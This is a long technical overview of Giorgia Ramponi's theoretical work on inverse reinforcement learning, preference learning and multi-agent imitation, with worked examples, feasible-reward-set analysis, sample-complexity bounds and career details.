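# Giorgia Ramponi's theoretical work on inverse reinforcement learning and learning from human feedback

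## Inferring rewards from people: the problem and Ramponi's career

Giorgia Ramponi is a computer scientist at the University of Zurich who works on the theory of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. Much of her research concerns the case in which nobody has written the reward down. Instead, someone who already knows what to do supplies examples of good behaviour, or says which of two results is better, and the program has to work out what that person wants. Inferring the reward from behaviour is called inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), because ordinary reinforcement learning goes from a reward to behaviour.

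The reward is obvious in a game like Go, where a player either wins or loses, but it is less obvious in most tasks. In *How AI Learns From Us and From Each Other*, an article for general readers, Ramponi gives comfort, fairness and trustworthiness as examples of things that are hard to turn into a reward. Even a reward that looks harmless can go wrong. In a well-known textbook example, a designer who wants a clean floor rewards a vacuum-cleaning robot each time it cleans up dirt, and the best policy under that reward is to dump the dirt out and clean it up again, indefinitely. People who cannot write down a good reward can often still show how to do the task, or recognise when someone has done it well, which is the practical reason for inferring rewards from them.

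### Decisions, demonstrations and games

Nearly all of the work uses one model, the Markov decision process (MDP). At each step, an agent in state s picks an action a and receives a reward r(s, a). The environment then moves to a new state with a probability that depends only on s and a. The process either stops after a fixed number of steps, called the horizon, or runs forever. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less. For example, a reward two steps ahead is multiplied by γ². The return is the discounted sum of all the rewards. With a reward of 1 at every step, no final step and γ = 0.9, the return is 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10.

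A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. Its value in a state is the expected return of an agent that starts there and follows the policy. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher value in any state. The action value, usually written Q(s, a), is the expected return of taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. Action values can be used to test whether a policy is optimal, because an optimal policy never picks an action when another action in the same state has a higher Q.

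In IRL the observer knows the states and actions but not the reward. Ramponi's doctoral thesis, *Challenges and Opportunities in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021), adopts the goal Stuart Russell stated in 1998, which is to determine the reward function that the expert is optimising. The observer works from either the expert's policy or, more realistically, a set of recorded trajectories, each a sequence of states and actions. Some methods also need the transition probabilities or a simulator for testing candidate rewards. Others use only the recordings, which matters when experiments are expensive or dangerous.

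IRL is a form of imitation learning, which means learning a policy from an expert's demonstrations without being told the reward. The other main form is behavioural cloning, which uses supervised learning to predict the expert's action in each recorded state. Cloning is simple and doesn't require a theory of what the expert wants, but it gives the learner little information about how to act in situations unlike any in the recordings. Ramponi says IRL is attractive because a learner can use the recovered reward to find an optimal policy in any environment, even one different from the expert's. This is true only if the recovered reward is close enough to the right one, and meeting that condition is most of the difficulty of IRL.

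Theorists compare methods by sample complexity, the number of observations or queries a method needs to bring its error below some ε with high probability. If that number grows like 1/ε², as it does when estimating an average from random draws, halving the error takes four times as much data. Sample complexity is meaningful only for a specified measure of error, and the choice of measure is not obvious in IRL because there may be no single correct reward to compare with.

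With several agents, the model becomes a Markov game, an MDP in which each agent has its own reward, and the next state and every agent's reward depend on what all of them do. One agent's best policy now depends on the other agents' policies, so a policy generally can't be called optimal on its own. The usual substitute is a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies from which no agent gains by deviating alone. The thesis uses matching pennies as an example. Two players each show heads or tails, and the first wins 1 from the second if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ. If both choose at random with equal odds, neither can do better by changing, so this is an equilibrium. If the first player instead shows heads 60% of the time, the second can always show tails and win an average of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 per round. The Nash gap is the most any one agent could gain by deviating alone, and later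 work on imitation in games uses it to measure error. A game can have more than one equilibrium, so even knowing everyone's rewards perfectly may not be enough to predict how they will behave.

### Why behaviour does not determine the reward

Inferring a reward from behaviour has no unique answer, even with more data. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, called this problem degeneracy, in which a large set of reward functions makes the same observed policy optimal.

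The smallest possible case, a single state with two actions a and b, already shows this. If an expert who always picks a is optimal, we can conclude only that r(a) ≥ r(b). The rewards r(a) = 1, r(b) = 0 fit, and so do r(a) = 100, r(b) = −5. The reward that is zero everywhere also fits, since every policy is optimal under it, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* points out. On a plot of r(a) against r(b), the rewards that fit fill half the plane, including the boundary line, and a thousand more observations of the expert picking a would not shrink that region.

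The feasible reward set contains every reward under which the observed behaviour is optimal or, in a game, an equilibrium. *Reward Compatibility* (2025) describes it as all the objectives the expert may be optimising. In the example, it is the half-plane r(a) ≥ r(b). In a full MDP, an action also affects which states come next, so the conditions compare action values instead of immediate rewards. The work of 2020–2022 gives the explicit form of these conditions and the number of samples needed to estimate the set.

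The definition depends heavily on the expert being optimal. Suppose the expert in the example picks b once in a hundred times. An optimal agent mixes two actions only if they are equally good, so the feasible set shrinks from a half-plane to the line r(a) = r(b), and the evidence that the expert prefers a is lost. *Reward Compatibility* also sets out one remedy, which is to assume that the expert falls short of the best return by an amount within a known range. If an expert who always picks a may fall short by up to 0.5, the condition loosens to r(a) ≥ r(b) − 0.5. This makes the set larger, and it now includes rewards under which b is slightly better. The analyst also has to know the range, which demonstrations alone do not provide.

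Most algorithms return one reward, so they need a rule for choosing within the set. Ng and Russell proposed picking the reward that separates the observed policy as sharply as possible from worse ones, which gives an efficiently solvable linear program. The choice of rule matters a great deal. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026), which deals with several imperfect demonstrators, notes that a constant reward still satisfies all the constraints in that setting, and that a solver may return it depending on how it breaks ties. The paper proposes adding information that the demonstrations lack, in the form of a baseline policy known or assumed to be much worse than the demonstrators, and choosing the reward with the largest gap between the demonstrators and the baseline.

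A sensible rule for choosing a reward can still produce a bad one. Suppose a driver can take the main road, a slower side road or a short cut across a playground, and always takes the main road. If rewards must lie between 0 and 1, the reward that most sharply separates the driver's choice from the alternatives gives the main road 1 and the other two 0. This reproduces the driver's behaviour perfectly. But if the main road is closed, a car that follows this reward has no reason to prefer the side road to the playground. The feasible set also contains rewards that rank the playground last, but the recordings give no basis for choosing them over the others.

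Another way to choose is to change the assumption about the expert. Maximum causal entropy IRL, which Gleave and Toyer (2022) described in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* as the most popular formulation of IRL at the time, assumes that the expert favours better actions but doesn't always take the best one. In the one-state example, the probability of each action is proportional to the exponential of its reward, so how often the expert picks b determines the difference between the two rewards. If the expert picks a about 73% of the time, then r(a) − r(b) = 1. This inference depends on the assumed form of the expert's mistakes, and if real mistakes have another form, the answer will be wrong without any sign of it in the fit.

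Another option is not to choose a single reward. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) treats the reward as only partly identified by the data, and describes the ambiguity that remains under given assumptions. The feasible set is the same kind of answer. It is less convenient than a single reward, because one cannot simply give a set to a learning algorithm and get a policy, but it separates what the expert's behaviour established from what the analyst added.

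### Comparisons as evidence

People can also reveal what they want through judgments, as when an annotator picks the better of two trajectories or two chatbot answers. The usual reason for collecting comparisons, given in *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatise on deep learning theory, is that they are often easier and more reliable than numerical scores. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a policy on a reward learned from human judgments, usually comparisons. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) describes RLHF as the standard approach to aligning language models with human preferences.

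To get from comparisons to a reward one needs an assumption about how people compare. The usual choice is the Bradley–Terry model, after two statisticians who published it in 1952. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) writes it for two trajectories, adding up the rewards along each without discounting. If the totals are R₁ and R₂, then

P(first preferred) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R₁ − R₂))).

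For returns of 2 and 1, this probability is 1/(1 + exp(−1)), or about 0.73. Adding 10 to both returns does not change it, because it depends only on their difference. Even unlimited comparisons therefore cannot determine the absolute level of a return. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) sets the level by convention, requiring the scores of all items to sum to zero.

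In other respects, comparisons under this model are more informative than an optimal expert's choices. Doubling every reward leaves an optimal policy optimal, but it raises returns of 2 and 1 to 4 and 2, which increases the probability of preferring the better option from 0.73 to 0.88. The zero reward fits any behaviour of an optimal expert, but here it predicts an even split on every pair, so a steady preference for one option is evidence against it. As with the imperfect expert, the extra information comes from the assumed pattern of error. Someone who chooses the better option 73% of the time may care little about the difference or may be paying little attention, and the model assigns the same difference in return in both cases.

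A further condition concerns which pairs people compare. *ResponseRank* (2025) cites the classical result that, for a fixed list of items, the best-fitting scores are unique up to an added constant if the graph of comparisons is strongly connected, meaning that a chain of recorded wins leads from any item to any other. If annotators compare poems only with other poems, their answers give no basis for scoring a poem against a piece of computer code. The formula need not be taken literally. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes it as a local approximation to a complex feedback process and says that using it does not commit anyone to the view that human values are a single number. This seems the right reading, though theorems that assume the model hold only as far as the approximation does.

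Demonstrations and comparisons thus leave different aspects of the reward undetermined, and *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* mentions the hope that one source of data may remove ambiguity left by another. Combining the two kinds of data is a stated aim of Ramponi's recent research.

### Career and public statements

Ramponi earned a master's degree in computer science at La Sapienza in Rome in 2017. She worked on networking and social network analysis before moving to reinforcement learning during her doctorate at the Politecnico di Milano. In her thesis acknowledgements, she writes that she started from zero with her adviser, Marcello Restelli. She defended the thesis in June 2021. From 2021 to 2023 she was a postdoctoral researcher at the ETH AI Center in Zurich, advised by Niao He and Andreas Krause and sponsored by Google Brain. The University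 of Zurich appointed her tenure-track assistant professor of artificial intelligence for cyber-physical systems from 1 February 2024, and she founded the Autonomous Learning and Predictive Intelligence (ALPI) Lab the same year. According to its website, the lab focuses mostly on theoretical reinforcement learning, imitation learning and multi-agent learning.

Two grants indicate where Ramponi's work is heading. In June 2024 she announced a Hassler Research Grant for a "Unified Feedback Integration Framework for Reinforcement Learning", meant to handle preferences, rewards and demonstrations together. In 2025 the Swiss National Science Foundation awarded her a Starting Grant, one of 41 from 425 applications, for "Multi-agent learning from demonstrations and human feedback". According to the University of Zurich's *SNSF Starting Grant for Giorgia Ramponi*, the project aims for multiple agents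 to learn from human behaviour and feedback instead of explicitly specified rewards.

Her inaugural lecture on 18 November 2024 was titled "Learning to Act: Reinforcement Learning and the Future of Decision-Making". University of Zurich's *Inaugural lecture by Giorgia Ramponi* (2024) announced an overview of sequential decision-making, its current limits and some proposed solutions, for fields such as robotics and finance. She comes closest to stating a general view in the magazine article, where she says she wants artificial agents whose behaviour stays "safe, efficient, and aligned with human intentions". She also reports that language models with stronger reasoning sometimes cooperated less in games, and concludes that "intelligence alone does not guarantee collaboration". In a job advertisement, *Research assistant (PhD position) in Reinforcement Learning at University of Zurich*, Ramponi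 (2026) lists alignment among several interacting language-model agents as one of the lab's topics, along with learning from human feedback and decision-making under safety constraints. Her public statements are technical, and none found so far takes a position on catastrophic risk from AI or on AI governance.

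## Recovering rewards from demonstrations, 2020–2022

IRL has no unique answer, so in her early papers on it, written at the Politecnico di Milano, Ramponi and her co-authors narrowed the class of rewards. They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as a car's speed and its distance from the vehicle ahead, so that only the weights are unknown. From 2021 she and her co-authors dropped that restriction and asked how well an observer can learn the whole feasible reward set.

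### Policy gradients as evidence

Most IRL methods need an expert who has finished learning. Ramponi, Drappo and Restelli (2020), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner*, consider an observer watching someone who is still learning, such as a driver practising on a new circuit. A beginner gets into bad situations that an expert never enters, and how the beginner's driving changes afterwards is evidence of what to avoid.

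Suppose the learner's policy has adjustable parameters θ, and let ψ(θ) list the expected discounted total of each feature under that policy. With reward weights ω, the expected return is the weighted sum ω·ψ(θ). A learner who follows the gradient of this return with step size α changes the parameters by

Δθ = α ∇ψ(θ) ω,

where the matrix ∇ψ(θ) records how a small change in each parameter alters each feature total. The weights enter linearly, so every update supplies linear equations for them. Take a policy with one parameter and a reward with two features. In the first update, raising the parameter increases the feature totals at rates 2 and 1, and with α = 0.1 the parameter moves by 0.5, so 2ω₁ + ω₂ = 5. In the second, the rates are 1 and −1 and the parameter moves by 0.1, so ω₁ − ω₂ = 1. The weights must be 2 and 1. Real data are noisy and the equations conflict, so the observer chooses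 the weights with the smallest sum of squared errors, which has a closed-form solution if the equations are independent enough.

An observer who sees only trajectories does not know the learner's parameters or step sizes, so the algorithm, LOGEL, first estimates each successive policy by behavioural cloning, then alternates between solving for the step sizes and solving for the weights. The equation contains only the product of the two, so doubling the weights and halving the step sizes fits equally well, and the data determine only the relative weights. The theory for this version covers only a single observed update by a learner with a Gaussian policy. When the parameters are known, the error bound shrinks as the observer collects more trajectories per policy, but observing more updates cannot eliminate it, because noise in the estimated gradients biases the solution.

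That bias had no visible effect in a gridworld with five regions of different reward, where five short trajectories per policy were enough once the observer had seen several updates. Ramponi and colleagues also compared LOGEL with an earlier method by Jacq and colleagues, which assumes that the learner's policy improves at every step. LOGEL recovered the weights for four kinds of learner, including Q-learning, which does not explicitly follow a policy gradient. The earlier method failed on the policy-gradient learner and needed more updates for two of the others. In MuJoCo, a physics simulator, LOGEL found a useful reward for a robot arm and a one-legged hopper, though training on the arm's recovered reward was slower. The earlier method failed on the hopper. The MuJoCo comparison is slightly uneven because the earlier method had to learn a neural-network reward from scratch, while LOGEL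 started from hand-picked features, which for the hopper were distance moved and size of action.

The same matrix is still useful when the expert has finished learning and makes no more updates. At an optimum the gradient of the return is zero, so the true weights satisfy ∇ψ(θ)ω = 0. When the matrix is estimated, this equation may have no exact solution. *Truly Batch Model-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning about Multiple Intentions* (Ramponi, Likmeta and colleagues, 2020) introduces Σ-GIRL, which adjusts the entries of the matrix until a solution exists, with a smaller penalty for adjusting more uncertain entries. The total penalty measures how well a set of weights explains an expert's data. The method needs no simulator and no further interaction with the environment.

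The same measure can be used to group experts by what they want. The user sets the number of groups. The algorithm then alternates between computing the probability that each expert belongs to each group, given the groups' current weights, and re-estimating each group's weights from all the experts, counting each in proportion to that probability. In a gridworld with puddles, two experts avoided the puddles by different routes and a third walked straight through. The algorithm grouped the first two together. Pooling their data helped, because the data from one of them alone did not yield the right weights.

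The team tested the method on real data from 14 Twitter accounts, using their decisions whether to retweet a post. One of the three groups had a weight of 0.78 on the post's popularity, and its four members were a bot, a company and two HR managers. The grouping is plausible, but nobody knows these accounts' true rewards. The team also used a crude model of what users saw, in which each had a 1% chance of seeing any given tweet from an account they followed.

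The same team, with one new member, extended the method in 2021 to an expert whose goals change. They divide a long record into periods, using dynamic programming to find the change points at which switching to new weights best explains the data. Their main example uses daily records from 1946 to 2010 for the dam on Lake Como, whose operator has to balance preventing floods on the shore against supplying water to farms downstream. With five periods, the weight on flood control rose from 0.33 in 1960–1988 to 0.94 in 1989–2002, after a record flood in 1987. From 2003, when severe droughts began, all the weight went to avoiding drought and meeting demand. These results fit the history well, but the fit may be weaker evidence than it seems because the researchers used their knowledge of the lake to settle on five periods. They also warned that the results depend heavily on the choice of features.

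### The explicit form of the feasible set

The error bound for Σ-GIRL holds only if exactly one set of feature weights fits the expert's behavior. *Provably Efficient Learning of Transferable Rewards* (Metelli, Ramponi and colleagues, 2021) studies every reward that fits the expert's behavior in an MDP with finitely many states and actions, without requiring reward features or a unique solution.

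They start from the definition of the action value, Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′|s, a) V(s′), where V is the value of the expert's policy and p gives the transition probabilities. If the expert is optimal, Q equals V for every action the expert plays and falls short of V by some amount ζ(s, a) ≥ 0 for every other action. Solving for the reward gives

r(s, a) = V(s) − γ Σ p(s′|s, a) V(s′) − ζ(s, a) · 1[expert never plays a in s],

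where the last factor is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Conversely, any choice of V and any non-negative ζ produces a feasible reward. The demonstrations reveal only which actions carry a penalty. They give no information about its size, or about V.

A small example shows how much freedom that leaves. Let γ = 0.9. From state 0, "left" leads to a state L and "right" to a state R, and the agent then stays there forever. The true reward is 1 for "right" and 0 for everything else, so the expert goes right. A second reward gives 9 for "left", 1 for "right", −1 for every step in L and 0 in R. Staying in L is worth −1/(1 − 0.9) = −10, so "left" is worth 9 + 0.9 × (−10) = 0 and "right" is worth 1, the same values as under the true reward. In the formula, the two rewards have the same ζ and differ only in V(L), which is 0 for the true reward and −10 for the other.

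The difference is harmless in this environment, but it would matter if "left" also led to R. Under the true reward, "right" would still be better, by 1 to 0. Under the second reward, "left" would be worth 9 and "right" 1, so an agent trained on it would wrongly choose "left".

Metelli and colleagues were aware of the problem and excluded it by assuming that every reward feasible in the source environment is also feasible in the target. They considered some assumption of this kind unavoidable with demonstrations from only one environment. This one is very strong, because every feasible set contains the reward that gives 0 for the actions the expert takes and −1 for all others. If the expert always takes the same action in a given state, as the sampling results require, the expert's old policy is the only optimal policy under that reward in any environment. The assumption can therefore hold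 only if the expert would act in the target exactly as in the source, and in that case a perfect copy of the old policy would work just as well.

The experiments were more encouraging than this suggests. The expert's policy for a 3 × 3 grid with an obstacle that blocked the agent 80% of the time transferred badly to grids where the obstacle was easier to pass, while a recovered reward led to the optimal policy. The theorem cannot explain this success, because the expert would have behaved differently in those grids. A more likely explanation is that all the experiments used rewards that depend only on the state, which leaves far fewer candidate rewards, and that the algorithm chose the one with the largest gap between the expert's action and the next best.

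### From estimation errors to sample complexity

In practice an observer estimates both the expert's policy and the dynamics, and each estimate adds its own error to the reward. For every reward r in the true set, Metelli and colleagues show that the estimated set contains some r̂ with

|r − r̂| ≤ (policy error) + γ |Σ (p − p̂)(s′|s, a) V(s′)|.

The policy error is ζ(s, a) for an action that the observer wrongly believes the expert plays, and 0 otherwise. If the expert is deterministic, one query per state removes this error. The assumption that the expert is optimal matters most here. If the expert in the example mistakenly goes left on that single query, the estimated set contains only rewards under which "left" is at least as good as "right", so it excludes the true reward.

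The second term depends on how much the values of the possible next states differ. Suppose one next state has value 10 and another has value 0, and the estimate shifts 5 percentage points of probability from one to the other. With γ = 0.9, the reward is then off by 0.9 × 0.05 × 10 = 0.45.

The simplest way to control these errors is to sample every state and action equally often. This requires a generative model, meaning a simulator that returns a random next state for any state and action the observer asks about. Metelli and colleagues also assume that the target's dynamics are known. The number of samples needed is then at most of order

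γ² R_max² S A / ((1 − γ′)² (1 − γ)² ε²),

ignoring constants and logarithms. S and A are the numbers of states and actions, and their product appears because the observer has to learn the dynamics of every pair. The 1/ε² is the usual price of averaging random draws. R_max is the largest reward, so R_max/(1 − γ) is the largest possible value of a state, which magnifies errors in the dynamics. The γ² comes from the discount on the next state. The remaining factor involves the target's discount γ′, because an error in the reward recurs at every step there and can add up to 1/(1 − γ′) times its size. With both discounts at 0.9, the discount terms together contribute a factor of 8,100. At 0.99 they contribute about 98 million.

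Here ε is the error in the optimal action values in the target, and the loss from acting on the recovered reward can be as large as 2ε/(1 − γ′). When the two discounts are equal, the bound on the number of samples grows with the fourth power of 1/(1 − γ), whereas ordinary reinforcement learning with a simulator needs a number that grows with the third power. The paper left open whether IRL is harder or the bound was loose.

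Uniform sampling wastes samples on actions that no sensible policy would take. In each round, the team's active algorithm, TRAVEL, computes how uncertain the reward still is for each state and action, and finds the policies that might still be near-optimal in the target. It then allocates the next batch of samples to minimise the largest possible error among those policies. The worse an action is compared with the best one, the fewer samples it needs. On a chain of six states with ten actions, TRAVEL reached near-optimal performance with less than half the samples that uniform sampling needed, although uniform sampling seemed to do better at the start.

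TRAVEL relies on a separate IRL algorithm to pick one reward from the estimated set, and the choice of algorithm affects the result. On 200 randomly generated MDPs, three established selection rules converged faster than picking a feasible reward at random, which did not easily bring the error near zero.

### Exploring without a simulator

A generative model lets the observer query any state directly, but a robot in an unfamiliar building has to walk to a room to find out what happens there, and each walk uses up data. In *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Lindner, Krause and Ramponi (2022) removed the generative model and gave what they believed to be the first sample-complexity guarantees for active IRL without one. Their agent starts each episode from a fixed state, acts for H steps, and sees the expert's recommended action in each state it visits.

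In this setting, recommendations alone are not enough for the agent to tell which rewards are consistent with them. In the paper's example, a person recommends the path to a carrot over the path to a treasure. The person may prefer carrots, or may prefer treasure but know that the path to it is nearly impassable. The agent must therefore learn about the paths as well.

The algorithm, AceIRL, keeps an upper bound on the reward error for each state, action and time step. The bound shrinks with the square root of the number of visits and is larger early in the episode, when mistakes have more time to accumulate. A simple version explores wherever the bound is largest. The full version predicts how much a planned set of episodes would reduce the bound and concentrates on policies that could still be optimal, which requires solving a convex optimisation problem in every round. It then runs the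 exploration policy, updates its estimates, and stops once the remaining error at the starting state is small enough.

As a benchmark, Lindner and colleagues showed that uniform sampling with a simulator needs at most about H⁵ R_max² S A/ε² samples. One of the five factors of H arises because the reward may change over time. In the worst case, AceIRL matches the sample complexity of active IRL with a simulator, and a second bound is tighter when the best actions are clearly better than the rest. AceIRL can probably match the simulator's worst case, despite having to reach states by acting in the environment, because error is measured only by performance from the starting state. The agent learns little about states that are very hard to reach, but a wrong reward there has little effect on that performance. In simulations, including a version of the four-path problem, AceIRL did significantly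 better than more naive exploration strategies.

These guarantees avoid the transfer assumption because the learned policy has to work only in the environment the agent explored. They still require an optimal expert who can advise the agent in every state it visits, and a state space small enough for the algorithm to count visits.

### Large state spaces and the limits of a set

Counting visits to each state is impractical when states are camera images or the positions of many cars. In *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?*, Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024) report that no existing algorithm for estimating the feasible set could handle large state spaces. They turned to linear MDPs, in which a limited number of features describes the dynamics. This structure makes large problems manageable in ordinary reinforcement learning. *Reward Compatibility*, the 2025 paper that also allows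 for imperfect experts, concludes that the structure does not make the feasible set manageable, because learning the set efficiently requires knowing exactly which actions the expert might take in every state, including states the expert never visits.

The paper also objects to the feasible set as an answer. The set is infinite, so no program can output it, and the paper regards it as a purely theoretical tool. The set also treats all rewards outside it as equally wrong. In the example above, it excludes both a reward that gives 1.01 for "left" and 1 for "right", with nothing afterwards, and one that gives 1,000 for "left". Yet under the first, an agent that followed the expert and chose "right" would lose only 0.01. *Reward Compatibility* instead gives each reward its own degree of error, which seems a clear improvement for anyone who has to choose one. This does not by itself solve the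 transfer problem, since the example's two original rewards both fit the expert perfectly.

The bounds also take the expert's discount factor as known. Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2025), in *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, extended the explicit formula to an unknown discount factor and found that the true value is not always the best choice. A lower discount factor reduces the number of policies that can be optimal, which limits overfitting to a small set of demonstrations, but it also makes the agent neglect distant rewards. Their error bound has one term for each effect and favours an intermediate discount factor when data are scarce. Experiments on four tasks supported this.

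### Experts in several environments

Transfer becomes much easier if the observer sees experts with the same reward in different environments. In the worked example, watching the expert in the rewired version is enough to reject the second reward, because an expert with that reward would go left and this one goes right. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give an exact condition for recovering the reward this way. They assume experts who randomise in the maximum-entropy way, so the observer can tell how much worse an action is from how often the expert takes it. Two such experts determine the reward up to an added constant if and only if a matrix built from the two environments' dynamics and discounts has rank 2S − 1, where S is the number of states.

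The condition can fail even when nothing important is missing. For the two versions of the example, the matrix has rank 4 instead of the required 5. The remaining ambiguity is a bonus that the agent receives in state 0 whichever way it goes, which doesn't affect any decision. Rolland and colleagues also prove that no number of experts can identify the reward if the state includes a variable that evolves independently of everything else, such as the weather. However, a person's liking for sunshine doesn't affect their choices if they can't influence the weather. A user only needs a reward that leads to good behaviour in the new environment, and the paper gives a separate, weaker condition for that.

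Those results assume full knowledge of the experts' policies. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) removes that assumption and gives guarantees for finite sets of demonstrations. It shows that a reward learned from at least two experts transfers to any dynamics if the experts' environments differ enough, and that a reward learned from one expert can transfer if the dynamics change only slightly.

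In November 2026, Ramponi returned to the problem with Villin, Freihaut and colleagues in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Because demonstrations are hard to collect, their method chooses the environments in which to ask for them. It first cycles through all the available dynamics to get a reliable estimate of the reward, then picks those that should reduce the remaining uncertainty most. The guarantee covers transfer to any dynamics, at a rate that does not depend on the number of available environments, and in experiments the method needed significantly fewer demonstrations. Instead of assuming, as the 2021 work did, that every feasible reward transfers, the method collects the evidence that makes transfer possible, provided that someone can observe the expert in sufficiently different environments.

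## Learning from several interacting agents, 2023–2026

A learner that copies a single expert perfectly gets the same reward as the expert, but in a game this may not last, because the other agents can change their behaviour once the learner replaces the expert.

Suppose a guard protects a building with two floors. Each night an intruder either stays away, which gives both of them 0, or hides on one floor while the guard searches one. The guard wins 4 from the intruder by searching the correct floor and loses 2 by searching the wrong one. A guard who picks a floor at random wins (4 − 2)/2 = 1 on average, so the intruder does best to stay away. These policies form a Nash equilibrium, and a recording of them contains only nights when the intruder stays away. A copy of the guard that always searches upstairs fits the recording, and it earns 0 like the original guard as long as the intruder stays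 away. But an intruder who notices the habit can hide downstairs and win 2 every night.

The Nash gap measures this weakness. Write π for the policies of all the agents, π₋ᵢ for everyone's except agent i's, and Vᵢ for agent i's expected return. Then

Nash gap(π) = max over i and πᵢ′ of [Vᵢ(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) − Vᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ)].

If the copied guard faces an intruder who stays away, the gap is 2, because the intruder could gain 2 by deviating and the guard nothing. The gap is zero exactly when the policies form a Nash equilibrium. Some papers on two-player games add the two players' gains instead of taking the larger one, which at most doubles the gap.

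### Large populations

In *On Imitation in Mean-field Games*, Ramponi, Kolev and colleagues (2023) applied this measure to games with very many identical agents, such as drivers in a city. A mean-field game replaces the individual agents with a distribution, the share of the population in each state at each step. An agent's reward and next state may depend on the distribution, but no single agent can change it. A policy is a Nash equilibrium if it is a best response to the distribution that results when every agent follows it.

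The difficulty of imitation depends on what the population affects. If the population changes only the rewards, as when people dislike a crowded beach but can reach it just as quickly, the problem reduces to imitating a single agent. With a cloning error of ε per step over H steps, the gap is then at most of order εH². Adversarial imitation, which matches how often the expert visits each state and takes each action there, has a bound of order εH, where ε is the error in matching those frequencies.

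Errors can compound if crowding also changes how agents move, as on a road where speed depends on the number of cars. A slightly wrong policy changes the traffic, which sends cars to different places and changes the traffic again. For this case, Ramponi and colleagues derived bounds for both methods that grow exponentially with the horizon. If each step enlarged a discrepancy by 10%, 50 steps would multiply it by about 117. These are upper bounds, so they do not prove that errors must grow this fast. They do cast doubt on the common shortcut of holding the population at the experts' distribution and applying a single-agent method, because this tests one imitator among experts rather than a whole population of imitators, which is the goal.

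Ramponi and colleagues propose comparing the experts' population with one in which everybody follows the learned policy. The learner then has to solve a mean-field control problem, choosing one policy for the whole population while accounting for its effect on the distribution. This reduces the bound to quadratic in the horizon. The paper gives a numerical illustration but leaves a practical algorithm to future work. The approach does not require the experts to cooperate. Ramponi and colleagues criticise an earlier method for assuming that experts maximise the population's total reward, because selfish drivers generally don't and the method can therefore infer the wrong reward.

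### Rewards that explain an equilibrium

Knowing the payoffs would have helped the copied guard more than the recording did, since anyone who knows them can work out how to search. But the recording reveals little about the payoffs. *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Freihaut and Ramponi, 2025) extends the feasible reward set, the set of rewards consistent with observed behavior, from one agent to Markov games. It shows how much these rewards can vary when only a single equilibrium is observed.

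Suppose two players always choose A. They could be playing either of these games, where each cell lists player 1's payoff first:

| Coordination game | Player 2: A | Player 2: B |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1: A | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |
| Player 1: B | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

| Prisoner's dilemma | Player 2: A | Player 2: B |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1: A | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Player 1: B | 0, 3 | 2, 2 |

The observation establishes only that neither player gains by switching to B alone, which is true in both games. It does not constrain player 1's payoffs when player 2 chooses B. But if player 2 switched to B, player 1 should also switch in the coordination game and stay with A in the prisoner's dilemma.

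The feasible set even contains rewards with equilibria that the true game lacks. In one of Freihaut and Ramponi's examples, both players get 2 if both choose A and −10 if both choose B. If they differ, the one who chose A gets −1 and the other gets 2. One player choosing A and the other B is an equilibrium under this reward, so agents trained on it could settle there. If the true game is the coordination game above, that outcome gives both players 0, and the player who chose B could gain 3 by switching. When play continues over time, the Nash gap can reach order 1/(1 − γ), the worst possible, even if the observer knows the equilibrium and the dynamics exactly.

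Freihaut and Ramponi's solution is entropy regularisation, which adds a bonus for randomising, weighted by λ, to each expert's objective. In a one-shot game, each player then behaves like the expert in maximum causal entropy IRL, choosing an action with probability proportional to exp(average payoff/λ), with the payoff averaged over the other player's choices. Economists call the result a quantal response equilibrium. Every action now appears in the data occasionally, so the observer learns something about the rest of the payoff table.

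Take the coordination game with λ = 2 for player 1 and λ = 1 for player 2. In equilibrium they choose A about 78% and 89% of the time. Let the observer know both values of λ and that the players have the same payoffs, but not what the payoffs are. Write x for the gain from matching a player who chooses A, and y for the gain from matching one who chooses B. The observed frequencies give

0.89x − 0.11y ≈ 2.58 and 0.78x − 0.22y ≈ 2.14,

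so x is about 3 and y about 1. This excludes the prisoner's dilemma, where y is −1.

Without the assumption of equal payoffs, each player would supply one equation with two unknowns. In general, a reward has an entry for every combination of actions, while a policy has one only for each of the player's own actions. Observers can therefore identify at most the reward averaged over the opponent's behaviour. Freihaut and Ramponi prove that observers can identify more than this average from two sufficiently different environments if the reward is a sum of one term for each player's action. This restriction is severe because it means that the immediate advantage of one action over another never depends on what the opponent does. That holds in the prisoner's dilemma above but not in the coordination game.

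With a simulator that they sample uniformly, the number of samples needed to estimate the regularised feasible set is at most of order

γ² R_max² S A B / ((1 − γ)⁴ ε² Δ⁴),

ignoring logarithms. This resembles the 2021 bound for one agent, with two new factors. B is the number of actions of the second player, and with more players the product keeps growing, so ten players with five actions each have almost ten million joint actions. Δ is the smallest probability with which either expert takes any action. If it is 0.01, the last factor alone is 100 million. The error ε refers to what a player could gain in the regularised game, which isn't quite the original Nash gap.

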